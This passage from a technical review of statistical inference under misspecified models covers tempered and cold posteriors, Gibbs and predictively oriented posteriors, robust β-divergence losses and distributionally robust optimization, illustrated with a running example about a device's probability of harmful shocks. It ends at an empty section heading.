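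Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, study rates that an analyst chooses from the data and that may change with the sample size. If the rate tends to zero more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. For the posterior mean to be as accurate as that estimate in large samples, the rate must fall more slowly than 1/√n. If the rate is proportional to 1/n, the effective number of observations stops growing and the prior continues to influence the posterior however large the sample. The coarsened posterior is designed to behave this way.

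Common methods can accidentally choose a learning rate that shrinks too fast for the posterior to concentrate. In one simulation, Ray and colleagues left a relevant variable out of a regression and recorded the rates that several methods chose with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. Safe Bayes settled near a constant rate, but cross-validation with log loss chose rates that fell roughly like 1/n. A likely reason is that the model assumed a noise variance of 1, when the omitted variable had raised it to 2. The predictions could only become wide enough if the coefficients remained uncertain, so the low rate compensated for the wrong variance but prevented the model from ever learning the coefficients.

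When the model was correct, the same kind of cross-validation selected an effectively infinite rate in about half the datasets. On samples from a survey of the wages of 28,155 American men, it selected an effectively infinite rate every time, while Safe Bayes, which is limited to rates of at most 1, nearly always selected a rate close to 1. The new theorems describe how the posterior behaves in each of these cases, but do not determine which rate an analyst should use.

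### Cold posteriors

Research on wrong models mostly recommends rates below 1. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported the opposite for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian averaging predicted worse than a single network trained in the standard way, but raising the posterior to a power above 1 improved the averaged predictions markedly. Such a posterior is called "cold" because the power corresponds to one over a temperature in physics.

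The finding was puzzling because a power above 1 counts the same evidence more than once. Researchers proposed several explanations:

- Wenzel and colleagues themselves suspected the prior. The usual choice is a normal distribution for every weight in the network, which may favour poor functions.
- Laurence Aitchison (2021) pointed to the way researchers assemble image datasets. They often keep only images on whose label several people agree. If S people label an image independently, the probability that they all choose a given label is its probability for one person raised to the power S, so the right rate is above 1.
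- Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021) attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. When they turned it off, the effect largely disappeared.
- Yijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that the effect indicates underfitting, meaning that the posterior fits the data less closely than it should, because of a poor prior, a poor likelihood or both.

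These explanations are compatible with one another. Aitchison's explanation resembles the normal example in which the data are less noisy than the model assumes and the central condition holds for learning rates up to 4. Underfitting describes the problem, and the other three explanations are possible causes of it.

McLatchie and colleagues see the cold posterior effect as an instance of a more general phenomenon, since cold posteriors predict as well as ordinary ones in many simple models when the sample is large enough. But their theorem shows that high rates do little harm in such models, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found a clear benefit. McLatchie and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks. No single explanation accounts for all the results on neural networks, and the best rate seems to depend on the data, the prior and the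 training procedure.

Interest in cold posteriors has meanwhile spread to other fields. Farris (2026), in *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference*, fits a model of how platinum responds to heat and pressure, with four physical parameters and four noise levels. Farris treats the negative log of prior times likelihood as an energy E, so that the posterior at temperature τ is proportional to e^(−E/τ). One simulation then yields the posteriors at all temperatures. The method selects the temperature that maximises the Fisher information,

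F = Var(E)/τ⁴

which was 0.24 for platinum, equivalent to raising both the prior and the likelihood to a power of about 4.

The cold posterior fit the thermal expansion measurements much more closely than the ordinary one. However, Farris judged it on the same measurements used to fit the model. Lowering the temperature always lowers the average energy, so a closer fit to those data does not by itself show that the predictions improved. Showing that would require measurements not used in the fit.

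## Replacing the likelihood with another loss, from 2006

A learning rate changes the weight on the log loss, but the posterior still concentrates on the candidate with the lowest expected log loss. To make it concentrate elsewhere, the analyst has to replace the log loss. This keeps the structure of Bayes' rule, which solves an optimization problem in which the log loss is only one term.

### Bayes' rule as an optimization problem

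Let q be any way of dividing probability among the candidates. The posterior is the q that minimises

E_q[total log loss on the data] + KL(q ‖ π)

The first term favours candidates that predicted the data well, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. In the first section's coin example, three heads gave the 50% candidate a total log loss of 2.08 and the 80% candidate 0.67. The objective is 1.37 if the probabilities stay at 50:50 and 1.36 if all the probability moves to the 80% candidate. The posterior from Bayes' rule, about 20:80, gives the lowest possible value, 1.14.

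The proof works for any loss ℓ(θ, x). Define q̂(θ) = π(θ) e^(−ℓ(θ, x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Then

E_q[ℓ] + KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ q̂) − log Z

Since Z does not depend on q, the minimum is at q = q̂. If ℓ is the log loss, e^(−ℓ) is the likelihood and q̂ is the ordinary posterior. With another loss, and a weight w in front of it, q̂ becomes the Gibbs posterior:

π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) e^(−wℓ(θ, x))

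Tong Zhang studied posteriors of this form in 2006 under the name information risk minimization. In 2008 Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner applied one to classification, using the number of misclassified examples as the loss. According to Jewson, they proved that this improved predictions when the logistic regression model was wrong.

### The coherence argument

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013; journal version 2016), Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued that the Gibbs posterior is a legitimate statement of belief, not merely a useful device. Their main requirement was coherence, meaning that updating on two observations in sequence must give the same result as updating on both at once. They proved that, within a broad class of divergences, only the KL divergence from the prior satisfies this requirement.

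Reversing the KL divergence to KL(π ‖ q) can make the result depend on whether the observations are processed one at a time or together. Suppose two candidates have equal priors, and each of two observations gives the first candidate a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0. Updating on the observations one at a time gives the second candidate a probability of 84%, but updating on both together gives 81%. With the usual KL divergence, the probability is 88% either way.

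The unknown quantity is the θ with the lowest expected loss under P*, and the prior expresses beliefs about where that θ lies, so the argument doesn't require a true model. With the log loss, this θ labels the candidate distribution closest to P*. But θ doesn't have to label a probability distribution. With the loss |θ − x|, it is the median of P*, and the analyst doesn't need to model the rest of the distribution.

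Coherence does not guarantee that the target is worth knowing, so the analyst has to choose a loss whose minimiser matters for the decision. For the device that receives shocks, one option is to record only whether each shock exceeds 6 and to use the log loss on that yes-or-no outcome. The target is then the true probability of harm, which is 0.58% here, whatever the shape of P*. With a uniform prior, the estimate is 0.70% after six harmful shocks in a thousand and 1.9% after none in 50. But this loss ignores the sizes of the shocks, so a near miss counts the same as a shock of zero. When a harm is too rare to have happened yet, the estimate mostly reflects the prior and the sample size.

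### The scale of the loss

Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the scale of the log loss, but other losses have no fixed scale. Switching from centimetres to millimetres, for example, multiplies squared error by 100, which has the same effect as using a learning rate of 100.

The scale w can determine whether the posterior finds the right answer. In Grünwald and Langford's example of an infinite list of classifiers, with the number of errors as the loss, the posterior finds the good classifier if w is 1. If w is 3, it favors bad classifiers that make few errors by chance, as it did under ordinary Bayes. The boundary is at about w = 2.

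Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w without recommending one. They suggest choosing it so that the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior, where the prior's loss is the log of the ratio of its peak density to its density at θ. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data. A normal likelihood would imply the same weight. They also suggest choosing w to match a confidence interval, as some methods for choosing a learning rate do. Jewson's review, more than a decade later, still lists the scale w as unsettled by the optimization view.

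### The β-divergence

Many of the replacement losses are meant to reduce the influence of outliers. The β-divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, leads to the loss

ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/β) p(x | θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ p(y | θ)^(1+β) dy

The first term lowers the loss of a candidate that gives the observation a high probability density. The second does not depend on the data, and it prevents a candidate from getting a low loss just by concentrating its density in a narrow spike. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the log loss, apart from a constant.

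An observation affects the estimate through the slope of the first term, which is the slope of the log loss multiplied by p(x | θ)^β. Observations that are less likely under the model therefore get less weight. If the candidate is N(0, 1) and β is 0.5, a shock of 2 has 37% of the weight of a shock of 0, a shock of 3 has 11%, and a shock of 6 has 0.01%. Moving one shock from 0 to 6 raises the log loss by 18 but raises this loss by only 1.26, and moving it further adds almost nothing.

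*On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) credits Abhik Ghosh and Ayanendranath Basu with the first posterior based on this loss, in 2016. They also derived a posterior influence function, which measures how the posterior responds to a tiny contamination of the data. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) generalizes this function to many other losses.

Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, tested the loss on 1,000 draws from

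0.99 · N(0, 1) + 0.01 · N(5, 25)

They fitted a single normal distribution with β = 0.5. Under the ordinary posterior, the fitted normal widened to cover the contamination and matched the other 99% of the data poorly, while the β posterior fitted that 99% well. In large samples, the formulas give a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 1.49 for the log loss, and a mean of 0.001 and a variance of 1.01 for the β loss.

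Other robust losses include the Hellinger and total variation distances, but these require a separate estimate of the data's density, which is hard to get in high dimensions. The β loss doesn't need this estimate, but Jewson and colleagues warn that in high dimensions every observation can look improbable, so a badly chosen β may discard most of the data.

They also set w to 1, on the grounds that the divergence has a standard form, and *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021) likewise treats the scale as settled. But the scale of the loss depends on the units of the data. Switching from centimetres to millimetres divides every density by 10 and therefore the loss by 10^β. With β = 0.5, a thousand observations in millimetres would count as much as 316 in centimetres.

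### Outliers that cause the harm

In the shock example, the outliers are the danger. If the analyst fits normal distributions with mean 0, the estimates converge to the following values:

| β | Fitted variance | Probability of a shock above 6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 2.20 | 0.0026% | 220 times too low |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.0000055% | 100,000 times too low |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.00000032% | 1.8 million times too low |

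With β = 0.5, the fit describes the ordinary shocks almost perfectly and treats the rest as noise. Unlike the log-loss fit, it is not conservative at lower thresholds, and it understates the probability of a shock above 3 by a factor of 8.

Now suppose the wide readings came from a faulty sensor, and the real shocks all follow N(0, 1). The true probability of harm is then one in a billion. The log-loss fit overstates it by a factor of about 26,000, and the robust fit by a factor of 3. The readings are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of the sensor to decide which loss to use.

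Jewson and colleagues recommend the KL divergence when the tails matter greatly. They argue for robust losses in decisions where rare cases matter less, such as choosing a treatment that works for most patients. They note that if a model is within ε of the truth in total variation, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then acting on the model loses at most 2ε in expected utility. N(0, 1) is within 0.032 of the true distribution of shocks, so the loss is at most 0.065. But the utility scale has to include the harm from an accident, and if an accident is a thousand times as bad as anything else at stake, a loss of 0.065 is 65 times as large as those other stakes.

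A robust fit can still help a safety engineer who examines the observations it discounts. Under the fit with β = 0.5, the chance that a thousand shocks include at least one above 6 is about 0.0003%, compared with 2.6% under the log-loss fit. One such shock is therefore much stronger evidence against the robust fit than against the log-loss fit.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the gap in Jensen's inequality

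PAC-Bayesian theory arrives at the Gibbs posterior from another direction, by bounding the loss on new data. McLatchie and colleagues, in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, use a bound of this type:

E[loss on new data] ≤ E[average loss on the sample + KL(q ‖ π)/λ] + λC²/n

Here n is the number of independent observations, the analyst fixes λ in advance, and C limits how much the loss can vary. For a loss between 0 and 1, C² can be 1/8. The bound holds for any q, even one chosen after seeing the data. The q that minimises it is the Gibbs posterior with w = λ/n.

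With 10,000 observations, a KL divergence of 5 nats and the best λ, about 630, the last two terms add up to 0.016. That is small enough for a useful guarantee on a classifier with a 20% error rate, but too large to establish that the probability of harm is below 0.1%.

The bound also concerns the average loss of the candidates, each judged on its own. In 2020 Andrés Masegosa argued that this makes ordinary posteriors poor for prediction when the model is wrong. An analyst who predicts with the whole posterior uses the averaged prediction, and White and colleagues give the relevant inequality, an instance of Jensen's:

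−log E_q[p(x | θ)] ≤ E_q[−log p(x | θ)]

The left side is the log loss of the averaged prediction. The right side is only an upper bound on that loss, and the bound is loose when the candidates' predictions differ. Ordinary Bayes minimises the right side plus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

This is misleading for the two shock candidates, N(0, 1) and N(0, 25). On the right side, the narrow candidate alone has an expected loss of 2.02 and the 95:5 combination has 2.05, so ordinary Bayes favors the narrow candidate. On the left side, the combination has the lower loss, at 1.60.

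### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues replace the right side of the inequality with the left. Write P_q for the prediction averaged over q, and S for a scoring rule such as the log loss. Their predictively oriented posterior, or PrO posterior, minimises

(λ/n) Σᵢ S(P_q, xᵢ) + KL(q ‖ π)

The Gibbs posterior with the same scoring rule minimises

(λ/n) Σᵢ E_q[S(P_θ, xᵢ)] + KL(q ‖ π)

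The only difference is whether averaging happens before or after scoring. Stacking also scores the combined prediction, but it combines separately fitted models and needs no prior over them. A PrO posterior spreads its probability over the parameter values of a single model, weighting each value roughly in proportion to the share of the data it explains best.

Using a PrO posterior means giving up coherence in Bissiri and colleagues' sense. An analyst cannot update it with a new observation alone, but has to recompute it from the full dataset.

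For the shocks, suppose the two candidates have equal priors and λ is √n, roughly the rate in the theorems. After a thousand shocks, the wide candidate typically has a weight of about 6%, and the estimated probability of harm is about 0.7%, slightly on the safe side. If the first 50 shocks are all ordinary, the wide candidate's weight at that point is still usually one or two per cent, and the estimate is roughly 0.2%. Stacking would give an estimate of one in a billion, because it has no prior to preserve some weight for the wide candidate.

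The simplest example in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from each of four distributions:

- N(0, 1), for which the model is correct
- a mixture of 20% N(−2, 1) and 80% N(2, 1)
- an equal mixture of N(−2, 1), N(0, 1) and N(2, 1)
- a Student t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails

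The score was the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by how similar their samples are. With the correct model, the PrO and Gibbs posteriors behaved alike. In the other three cases, the Gibbs posterior still settled near one mean, while the PrO posterior spread out and its predictions matched the shape of the data much better.

The second case shows why one mean is not enough. Ordinary Bayes would converge to N(1.2, 1), which gives a value below −2 a probability of 0.07%, when the true probability is 10%.

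### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems compare the two posteriors by their expected divergence from P*, measured with whichever score the analyst chose. They assume independent data and a prior with enough probability in the right places. With λ close to √n, McLatchie and colleagues prove three results:

- If the model is correct, the PrO posterior predicts at most slightly worse than the Gibbs posterior. The difference shrinks like log(n)/√n for bounded scores.
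- If some mixture of candidates is closer to P* than any single one (Grünwald and van Ommen's "bad" misspecification), the PrO posterior predicts strictly better once n is large enough, and its predictions approach those of the best mixture.
- If some mixture equals P*, the predictions converge to P* itself.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average loss. Inserting the best mixture into this bound leaves only terms that shrink with n. The Gibbs posterior concentrates on the best single candidate, so more data does not close the gap between that candidate and the best mixture.

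The third result applies to the analyst who considers only normal distributions with mean 0, because the true distribution of the shocks is a mixture of two of them. If the prior puts enough probability near variances of 1 and 25, the PrO posterior converges to that mixture. A corollary is that its probability for any ordinary fixed event, such as a shock above 6, converges to the true probability.

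This convergence is in absolute terms and may be slow. After a million observations, log(n)/√n is still 0.014, more than twice the probability of harm. The theorem also bounds the divergence only up to an unknown constant. A rate of √n slows learning even when the model is correct. The theory then guarantees that the error in a parameter shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

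If no mixture equals P*, the predictions generally remain miscalibrated, but they can still be much better than those of ordinary Bayes. One test used about 78,000 galaxy and quasar redshifts, most of them low but with a long tail of high values. At nominal levels above 90%, the ordinary posterior's prediction intervals were overconfident, and the PrO posterior's coverage was far better.

McLatchie and colleagues also use the posterior's shape to criticise models. In data on 5,988 golf putts, the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they read as a possible sign of two groups of golfers. However, each putt either succeeds or fails, so mixing two curves only changes the average success rate at each distance, and a single curve of a different shape would fit equally well.

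Outliers are again a problem when choosing a score. McLatchie and colleagues expect a robust score, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, to roughly recover the mixture that generated the uncontaminated data, and they expect the log loss to behave very differently. The log loss is safer when rare shocks cause harm.

### Uncertainty about a model's form

White and colleagues (2026) applied the method to incomplete physical models. In their main example, a pollutant moves through groundwater, and the analyst infers the water's velocity and a diffusion coefficient from 64 noisy concentration readings. The analyst's equations leave out dispersion, the extra spreading that uneven ground causes.

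The ordinary posterior concentrated tightly around wrong values for both parameters, and its predictions missed much of the data. The prediction-oriented posterior stayed wider, its intervals covered the data, and its parameter estimates were less biased. White and colleagues then added an approximate dispersion term with two more unknown parameters. This narrowed the prediction-oriented intervals, which still covered the data, but the ordinary posterior remained overconfident. The extra term also reduced the bias in the diffusion coefficient but increased it in the velocity.

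Computing the averaged prediction takes a lot of computation, because a few parameter values can dominate the average. In a simpler test, which fitted a straight line to 40 points from a curve, an estimate of the prediction-oriented loss from 100 random parameter values could be wrong by about 600%, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary loss. An accurate estimate took 10,000 values. Using that many at each of the test's 5,000 optimization steps would require 50 million runs of the model, too many for most physical simulations.

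For the groundwater problem, White and colleagues therefore estimated the predicted density at each location separately and ignored the correlations between locations. In the straight-line test, doing this raised the combined variance of the two parameters from 0.435 to 1.956, which they attribute to losing correlations that would otherwise constrain the parameters. Scoring all the points jointly also has a drawback, because it treats the whole dataset as one observation. A mixture cannot give a single observation a higher probability than the best candidate in the mixture does, so only the prior keeps the posterior from collapsing.

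## Distributionally robust optimization and its spread in the 2010s

The methods so far all try to improve the estimated distribution. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, keeps the estimate but allows for the possibility that it is wrong. The analyst specifies an ambiguity set U, a set of distributions that might be the true one, and chooses the action a whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest:

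min over a of [ max over P in U of E_P[loss(a, X)] ]

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) describe the field as a blend of two older methods. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, minimises the expected loss under a single distribution, so it can perform badly if that distribution is wrong. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which can make it too cautious to be practical.

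Suppose approving the device that receives shocks leads to a loss of 1,000 if a shock causes harm and no loss otherwise, while refusing it leads to a loss of 1. A regulator who trusts a single distribution approves the device if the probability of harm is below 0.1%. Under DRO, the regulator approves it only if the highest probability of harm in the ambiguity set is below 0.1%.

Kuhn and colleagues note that optimizing for the best distribution in the set, instead of the worst, recovers many estimators from robust statistics. The two kinds of robustness can therefore treat the same outliers in opposite ways. The β-divergence of the previous section discounts large shocks, while DRO gives them extra weight when they cause the loss.

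### Scarf's inventory problem and moment sets

The field usually traces itself to a paper that Herbert Scarf published in 1958. A newsvendor must order papers before knowing the demand, and knows only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let each unsold paper cost h and each missed sale cost b. If the ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the order with the smallest worst-case loss is

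μ + (σ/2) [√(b/h) − √(h/b)]

as long as the mean is large enough compared with σ. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, h = 1 and b = 4, the newsvendor orders 115 papers. The worst distribution for that order gives a demand of 90 with probability 80% and 140 with probability 20%, and the expected loss is 40. A newsvendor who assumed normal demand would order 117, so the precaution hardly changes the decision. But if a missed sale costs 99, the robust order is 198 papers and the normal one is 147. The shape of the distribution matters much more when the decision depends on rare, high demand.

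Sets defined by means, variances and similar averages are called moment sets. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, is the solution to a worst-case problem over such a set. Its one-sided version applies to the shocks. Among all distributions with mean 0 and variance v, the highest probability of a value of at least t is

v / (v + t²)

The closest normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the true one, so the analyst can use v = 2.2 even though the normal shape is wrong. The bound on the probability of harm is then 2.2/38.2, or 5.8%. The true probability is 0.58%, so the bound overstates the risk tenfold, which is safer than understating it. If the analyst is unlucky and the first 50 shocks are all ordinary, with a variance of about 1, the bound is 2.7%, which is still above the true probability.

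In practice the analyst has to estimate the mean and variance. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for errors in both. For a single quantity with estimated mean m and variance s², it contains every distribution P with

(E_P[X] − m)² ≤ γ₁ s² and E_P[(X − m)²] ≤ γ₂ s²

They showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

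Very different distributions can share the same moments, so even with unlimited data, a moment set contains distributions that the data have ruled out. Suppose all the shocks to another device follow N(0, 1), so that its true probability of harm is one in a billion. The bound stays at 2.7% however much data the regulator has, so the regulator never approves the device. The bound would fall below 0.1% only if the standard deviation were below 0.19.

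### The dual formula for a KL ball

To use more of the information in the data, researchers turned to sets of distributions close to an estimate. One such set, the KL ball of radius r around an estimate Q, contains every distribution P with KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ r. Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues used a KL ball around a normal distribution in 2003, and Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues studied neighbourhoods of this kind more generally in 2013.

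Searching through infinitely many distributions for the worst one looks difficult, but an identity reduces it to a search over a single number. Write ℓ(x) for the loss of a given action. For any λ > 0, define a tilted version of the estimate, which gives more probability to outcomes with high losses:

Q_λ(x) = Q(x) e^(ℓ(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(ℓ(X)/λ)]

The identity behind the Gibbs posterior, with −ℓ/λ as the loss, then gives

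E_P[ℓ] = λ KL(P ‖ Q) + λ log Z − λ KL(P ‖ Q_λ)

The last divergence cannot be negative, and KL(P ‖ Q) is at most r inside the ball. So for every P in the ball and every λ,

E_P[ℓ] ≤ λr + λ log E_Q[e^(ℓ(X)/λ)]

The best bound comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. Usually Q_λ then lies exactly on the edge of the ball and attains the bound, so

max E_P[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_Q[e^(ℓ(X)/λ)] }

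Kuhn and colleagues derive a more general form of this dual formula for a family of divergences. The Gibbs posterior shifts probability towards candidates with low losses, whereas the worst-case distribution shifts it towards outcomes with high losses.

### A KL ball around the fitted normal distribution

Let the loss be 1 if a shock exceeds 6 and 0 otherwise. Tilting then multiplies the density of all shocks above 6 by one constant and the density of all others by another. If the estimate gives harm a probability q, the highest probability in the ball is the largest p that satisfies

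p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ r

Around the closest normal distribution, N(0, 2.2), the results are:

| Radius (nats) | Highest probability of harm | Compared with the true 0.58% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026% | 220 times too low |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 12 times too low |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 2 times too low |
| 0.025 | 0.57% | about right |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 3 times too high |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 6 times too high |
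| 1 | 13% | 23 times too high |

A radius just above 0.025 covers the true probability of harm, and the regulator refuses the device at any radius above 0.0027. Containing the whole true mixture requires a radius nearly nine times as large, because the mixture's KL divergence from N(0, 2.2) is 0.22. The highest probability of harm is then 3.5%. The larger radius makes the bound more cautious, but it also ensures that the bound is at least the true probability at every threshold, not only at 6.

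A radius this large gives a loose bound for safe devices. If the shocks follow N(0, 1) and the analyst has fitted that distribution correctly, a ball of radius 0.22 still allows a 1.4% probability of harm. The estimate falls from one in 38,000 to one in a billion, but the bound falls only from 3.5% to 1.4%, because the bound p depends roughly on the logarithm of the estimate q.

The worst distribution also depends on the loss, so an analyst can't reuse one pessimistic distribution for every question. If the loss is the square of the shock, the worst distribution within 0.2 nats of N(0, 2.2) is N(0, 4.8). Under that distribution the probability of harm is 0.3%, about half the true figure, although it is 3.3% under others in the same ball.

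### Events that the estimate treats as impossible

If Q gives an event zero probability and P does not, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite. A KL ball of any radius around Q therefore excludes every distribution under which such an event can happen. This hardly matters when Q is a normal distribution, which gives every interval some probability. But many analysts centre the ball on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n past observations a probability of 1/n and everything else zero. The ball then contains only reweightings of those observations. If none of 50 observed shocks is above 6, the highest probability of harm within the ball is zero at any radius.

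Swapping the two distributions removes this restriction. The set of all P with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ r, which Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set, includes distributions that give unseen events a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). With 50 harmless shocks and r = 0.06, the highest probability of harm in the set is 5.8%. If each shock had this probability of causing harm, 50 harmless shocks in a row would have a 5% chance.

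Another option is to measure closeness by how far probability has to move. Imagine two distributions as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance (of order 1) is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, centred a Wasserstein ball on the training data. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the resulting problem reduces to a finite convex program, and in many cases to a linear one. The journal version appeared in 2018. The dual formula for this ball is

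max E_P[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_Q[ max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ|z − X|) ] }

Each observation X may move to a worse place z, at a price of λ per unit of distance.

Suppose the two largest of the 50 shocks are 2.2 and 1.9. Moving the largest to just above 6 adds 3.8/50, or 0.076, to the distance and raises the probability of harm from zero to 2%. If the radius is 0.1, the remaining 0.024 is enough to move about 29% of the second observation's probability, which brings the total to 2.6%. The bound now depends on how close the shocks came to causing harm, so a near miss affects it more than a shock of zero does. It also depends on the choice of distance. An engineer who thinks a failure could suddenly produce very large shocks may want a distance with a smaller penalty for moving probability a long way.

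Total variation distance does not depend on how far probability moves. In a total variation ball of radius r, a distribution can give any event up to r more probability than the estimate does. The ball suits data in which some fraction comes from an arbitrary source, as in Peter Huber's 1960s model of contamination.

The choice among these sets makes a large difference. Each of the following is the smallest set of its kind around N(0, 2.2) that contains the true distribution of the shocks:

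| Ambiguity set | Radius | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Same mean and variance | none | 5.8% |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.35 | 10% |
| Total variation ball | 0.18 | 18% |

All four bounds are conservative, by factors of 6 to 31. But the analyst would need to know P* to calculate the three radii.

### Robustness as regularization

Regularization adds a penalty to the average loss to keep a model from fitting the training data too closely. Machine learning researchers used such penalties long before anyone connected them to ambiguity sets. The connection is easiest to see for a line through the origin that predicts y as θx, with the absolute error |y − θx| as the loss. Moving x by a distance d changes the loss by at most |θ|d. If a Wasserstein ball lets the inputs move by r on average, the worst expected loss is

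average loss + r|θ|

Minimising this is the same as fitting the line with a penalty on the size of its slope. Kuhn and colleagues describe similar results for many convex losses, with the steepest slope of the loss in place of |θ|.

For a small KL ball the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss:

max E_P[ℓ] ≈ E_Q[ℓ] + √(2r · Var_Q(ℓ))

This approximation can dangerously understate the risk of rare events. For a shock above 6 and a radius of 0.025, it gives 0.12%, whereas the exact bound is 0.57%. The formula holds as r tends to zero with Q fixed, and 0.025 is a large radius for an event with a probability of 0.0026%.

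### Choosing the radius

Most of the theory chooses the radius to cover sampling error. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes the method's purpose as protection against sampling errors. If the set has a 95% probability of containing the true distribution, then with at least that probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for all actions at once. The analyst can therefore search for the best action without invalidating the bound. This guards against the optimizer's curse, the tendency to favour actions that the model is too optimistic about.

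For a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution, the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) when each observation consists of d > 2 numbers. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much if d is 10. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a radius of order 1/√n is enough in some problems, such as linear prediction. In those problems, the precaution becomes negligible compared with the sampling error if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the ambiguity set dominates the result if it shrinks more slowly.

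For KL and likelihood sets, the radius r can shrink like 1/n because its effect on the loss grows with √r. In large samples, a radius of 1.92/n gives a 95% confidence interval for a single expected loss. This works well for the shocks when the set is centered on the empirical distribution. If six of a thousand observed shocks are harmful, the probability of harm is at most 1.2% under any distribution in the likelihood set.

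If the ball is centred on the fitted normal distribution, the same radius is too small. After a thousand shocks, the highest probability of harm in the KL ball is 0.08%, which is 7 times too low, so the regulator approves the device. After a hundred thousand shocks, the bound is 0.0064%, which is 90 times too low. The bound gets worse because the ball shrinks towards the normal distribution closest to the truth, which stays the same distance from the truth however much data is collected.

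An analyst can rely on the empirical distribution alone, without candidate models, only if the data contain enough harmful shocks to count and future shocks follow the same distribution as past ones. A model is most useful when these conditions fail, and the radius must then cover the model's own error.

One cannot find such a radius from the data alone. Suppose one shock in a million is around 2,000 in size. Such shocks would contribute about 0.9 nats to the KL divergence from N(0, 2.2), four times the divergence of the mixture, yet a sample of 10,000 shocks would have only a 1% chance of including one. Data can therefore be used to reject a radius as too small, but not to confirm that it is large enough without further assumptions. Andrews and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the size of misspecification in economic models.

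Testing different radii on held-out data can show which radius leads to good decisions on average under the conditions that produced the data, but it does not solve this problem either, because it provides little information about harms absent from those data. An engineer might instead check how far earlier devices' shocks were from the normal distributions fitted to them. This adds outside evidence but assumes that the new device is like the old ones.

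### Bayesian ambiguity sets

A Bayesian analyst can build an ambiguity set from the posterior over candidate distributions. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Alexander Shapiro and colleagues put a KL ball around each candidate, find the worst expected loss in each ball, and average these losses over the posterior. The posterior accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, while the balls account for errors in the model itself. When the balls are small, the method amounts to a trade-off between the mean and standard deviation of the loss.

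In their experiments with limited data, the method beat both ordinary Bayesian averaging and DRO with a KL ball around the empirical distribution. It also beat Wasserstein DRO when the model was correct, but did worse when the model was misspecified. A wrong model still determines where the balls are centred. For the shocks, the posterior for the variance concentrates near 2.2, so after a few thousand shocks the bound is practically that of a single KL ball around N(0, 2.2). That bound is conservative only if the radius is above 0.025.

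Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, take the worst case over one set instead of averaging many worst cases. They propose two such sets. One contains the distributions P whose average KL divergence from the candidates, weighted by the posterior, is at most r:

E_posterior[KL(P ‖ P_θ)] ≤ r

The other is a KL ball around the averaged prediction:

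KL(P ‖ E_posterior[P_θ]) ≤ r

By Jensen's inequality, a distribution's divergence from the averaged prediction is never larger than its average divergence from the individual predictions. The ball around the averaged prediction therefore contains the set defined by average divergence at the same radius, and gives a bound at least as cautious.

Under certain conditions, both sets have dual formulas that turn the problem into a single minimisation. Dellaporta and colleagues found that their methods outperformed the earlier Bayesian version on the newsvendor problem, and were about as robust but faster to compute on a portfolio problem. The gains are in the quality and speed of decisions at a given radius, which must still be chosen by other means.

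### Group DRO for neural networks

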